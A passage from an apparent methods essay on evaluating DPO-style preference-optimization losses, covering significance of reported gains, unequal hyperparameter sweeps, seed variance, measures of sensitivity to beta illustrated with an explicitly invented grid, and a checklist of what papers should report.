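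On Llama 3B, p was 0.014 for the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate and for ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. It was 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.443 for MT-Bench. With eight tests across the two models, a Bonferroni correction would require p below 0.006 for each, which is lower than this test can produce.

The repetition on Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B is stronger evidence than the p-values, and so are the comparisons that use the same score in both types of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran these comparisons with two scores from other papers. The pairwise version led by 0.2 and 0.3 points on Qwen 7B, and by 2.4 and 0.9 points on Qwen 14B.

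Neither check covers training seeds. Each setting seems to have only one training run, so comparing the three best settings shows how results vary with β or the learning rate, but reveals little about how they vary with the seed alone. This probably doesn't matter for the 5.1-point difference between the group averages on Llama 8B, which would have a standard error of 1.4 points if the run-to-run standard deviation were 2 points. But new seeds could easily change the order of the losses within each group and the narrow separation on Mistral.

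Cal-DPO does not fit the grouping neatly. At its tuned β, its first update points in the same direction as IPO's, yet it finished 5 points lower on Llama 8B. The gap must develop later in training or depend on the settings chosen for each loss.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 DPO variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each with five seeds. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But if the variants were equally noisy, a variant would have needed to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected significance test. The study is therefore good evidence against large gains but weak evidence against gains of 2 or 3 points.

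### The case for new losses

Im and colleagues presented N-DPO, a new loss that adds a penalty to length-averaged DPO, at the same conference as Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison. They report that it beat DPO on all three models, by 0.9 to 3.3 points of length-controlled win rate.

If the sweep covered every combination of the listed values, N-DPO had 45 settings and DPO had 9. SimPO with N-DPO's penalty added had 48, and plain SimPO had 45. With those nearly equal numbers of settings, SimPO with the penalty beat plain SimPO on only one of the three models.

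This looks like unequal tuning, but the evidence is mixed. Im and colleagues chose settings by their AlpacaEval 1 scores, and on that benchmark DPO's best setting narrowly beat N-DPO's on two of the three models, even though N-DPO had more settings to choose from. A bigger concern is that, on every model, DPO's best β was the lowest value tried.

The new loss may also help in ways a chat win rate doesn't measure. On seven general benchmarks, DPO lowered Llama's average by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared peak scores on the trained tasks and didn't measure such side effects, so two losses could tie in their comparison and still differ in how much they damage other abilities.

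Baselines can also do badly because someone else's settings don't suit them. In the reproduction by Khorasani and colleagues, β-DPO won only 8.6% of comparisons with plain DPO on Llama 8B, and its answers were 2.3 times as long. In Liao and colleagues' results, β-DPO beat DPO in three of four setups, so the 8.6% win rate probably reflects an unsuitable setting or a failed run. Khorasani and colleagues say they didn't retune the baselines exhaustively.

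### Putting a number on sensitivity

Researchers often call a method "robust to β" without defining robustness. There are at least four ways to measure it, and they can give conflicting results. The grid below uses invented numbers to show one loss on two tasks, with chat win rate first and maths accuracy second.

| β | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 / 58 | 22 / 61 | 25 / 64 |
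| 0.03 | 21 / 59 | 27 / 63 | 29 / 60 |
| 0.01 | 24 / 60 | 30 / 58 | 25 / 52 |
| 0.003 | 26 / 59 | 28 / 54 | 14 / 40 |

#### The cost of missing β by a factor of three

The best chat score is 30, at β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At the same learning rate, raising β about threefold lowers the score by 3 points, and reducing β about threefold lowers it by 2. If the developer retunes the learning rate for each β, the drops are 1 and 2 points. A report has to state whether the learning rate was fixed or retuned. For maths, the best β is at the upper edge of the grid, so the effect of raising it further is unknown.

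#### The share of settings within noise of the best

With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point, two single runs can differ by about 2.8 points through noise alone. Three of the 12 chat scores (25%) are that close to the best. If the standard deviation were 2 points, seven of the 12 would be within the noise range, and the method would look more robust only because the noise had grown. Comparisons between methods therefore need one fixed tolerance. They also need similar sweep ranges, since adding a row of bad values lowers the share of scores close to the best.

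#### The best score after n trials

*Show Your Work* (2019) recommends plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. For the chat scores, drawing settings at random without repeats gives these values:

| Settings tried | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 24.2 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 30.0 |

A rival loss that scored 28 at every setting would win this comparison after three trials but lose it after six. The curve shows both results, while a table of best scores shows only the second. *Show Your Work* also used the method to estimate the budgets behind published results, and in one example the baselines' budget was too small.

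Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimator is biased, and they supplied an unbiased one. The original draws settings with replacement, so 12 draws can miss the best setting. For this grid it gives 29.5 at 12 trials, although the 12 runs did find a score of 30. The table uses the unbiased version, which for n draws from N sorted scores v₁ to v_N is

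Σ vᵢ·C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

#### The gain from tuning for each task

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares tuning each task separately with using the best single setting for all tasks. In the grid, the best shared setting is β = 0.03 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which scores 27 on chat and 63 on maths, an average of 45. Separate tuning gives 30 and 64, an average of 47. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 2 points. Scores on different scales would need rescaling before averaging.

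A loss could be very sensitive to β on every task and still score zero here if the same β were best everywhere, since users could then tune once. The result also depends on which tasks the researchers include. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that looked insensitive on three classic control tasks but sensitive when a fourth, Lunar Lander, was added.

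This last measure would be especially useful for DPO-family losses because the best β changes so much between tasks. Calculating how much performance is lost by using one value for every task would require scores for the same settings on each task, and papers rarely publish them.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a sweep, with the question to ask when an item is missing.

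| Item | Question if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The exact loss, and whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities | Does this β mean the same thing in other code? |
| Every range searched, for baselines too | Was the baseline's best value on an edge? |
| Runs per method, including pilots and failed runs | How well would the baseline do with as many runs? |
| The selection rule and its prompts | Did the final test prompts help choose the setting? |
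| The scores of every run | How much worse are neighbouring settings? |
| The number of seeds and what they change | Did the researchers repeat training or only the evaluation? |
| Intervals and the noise they cover | How much wider would they be with new training runs? |
| Achieved KL and average answer length | Did the winner only move further or write more? |

Even careful papers leave some of these questions open. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates on Llama 8B, but only 0.06 to 0.15 on Mistral for the same benchmark. The raw win rates have similar errors on both models, so the length-controlled errors may not reflect the same sources of noise. They also measured KL on answers sampled at temperature 0.9, with each token drawn from the 40 most likely, which doesn't quite estimate the policy's own KL.

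In Im and colleagues' appendix, the AlpacaEval 2 scores for N-DPO differ from those in the main results, but the AlpacaEval 1 scores are the same. The length-controlled scores differ by 1.9 to 4.4 points, more than N-DPO's lead over DPO on each model. A different judge version could explain the difference, which is a good reason to report the judge and decoding settings with every table.

Publishing every run also lets other researchers test selection rules on the results without training anything. Mahadik and colleagues present their DPO grids as an offline benchmark for this purpose.

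A complete description can be short. This one is invented, and it follows the 40-run plan for comparing two methods:

> DPO and SimPO start from the same supervised 8B model and train all its weights for one epoch with AdamW. DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, while SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and keeps γ/β at 0.5. Each method has 12 grid runs (DPO: β = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1; SimPO: β = 0.5, 1.5, 5; both: learning rates 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶) and 2 runs outside the grid. The selected setting for each method has the highest win rate on 500 development prompts among settings that lose at most 2 points on GSM8K. Each selected setting is then trained with six new seeds, which change only the data order. The mean length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 27.1% for DPO and 28.0% for SimPO, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 points across seeds. SimPO's mean is 0.9 points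 higher (95% interval −0.3 to 2.1, which accounts for variation across training seeds but not for the choice of prompts). Average KL is 24 nats per answer for DPO and 31 for SimPO, and average answer length is 410 tokens for DPO and 395 for SimPO. The appendix lists all 40 runs.

When a paper leaves the important questions unanswered, you may learn more from a few extra baseline runs than from a close reading. If the baseline's best value fell at the edge of the range searched, the most useful runs are those just past that edge. For DPO in Im and colleagues' comparison, that means trying β = 0.003 on Llama and 0.01 on Mistral and OLMo.
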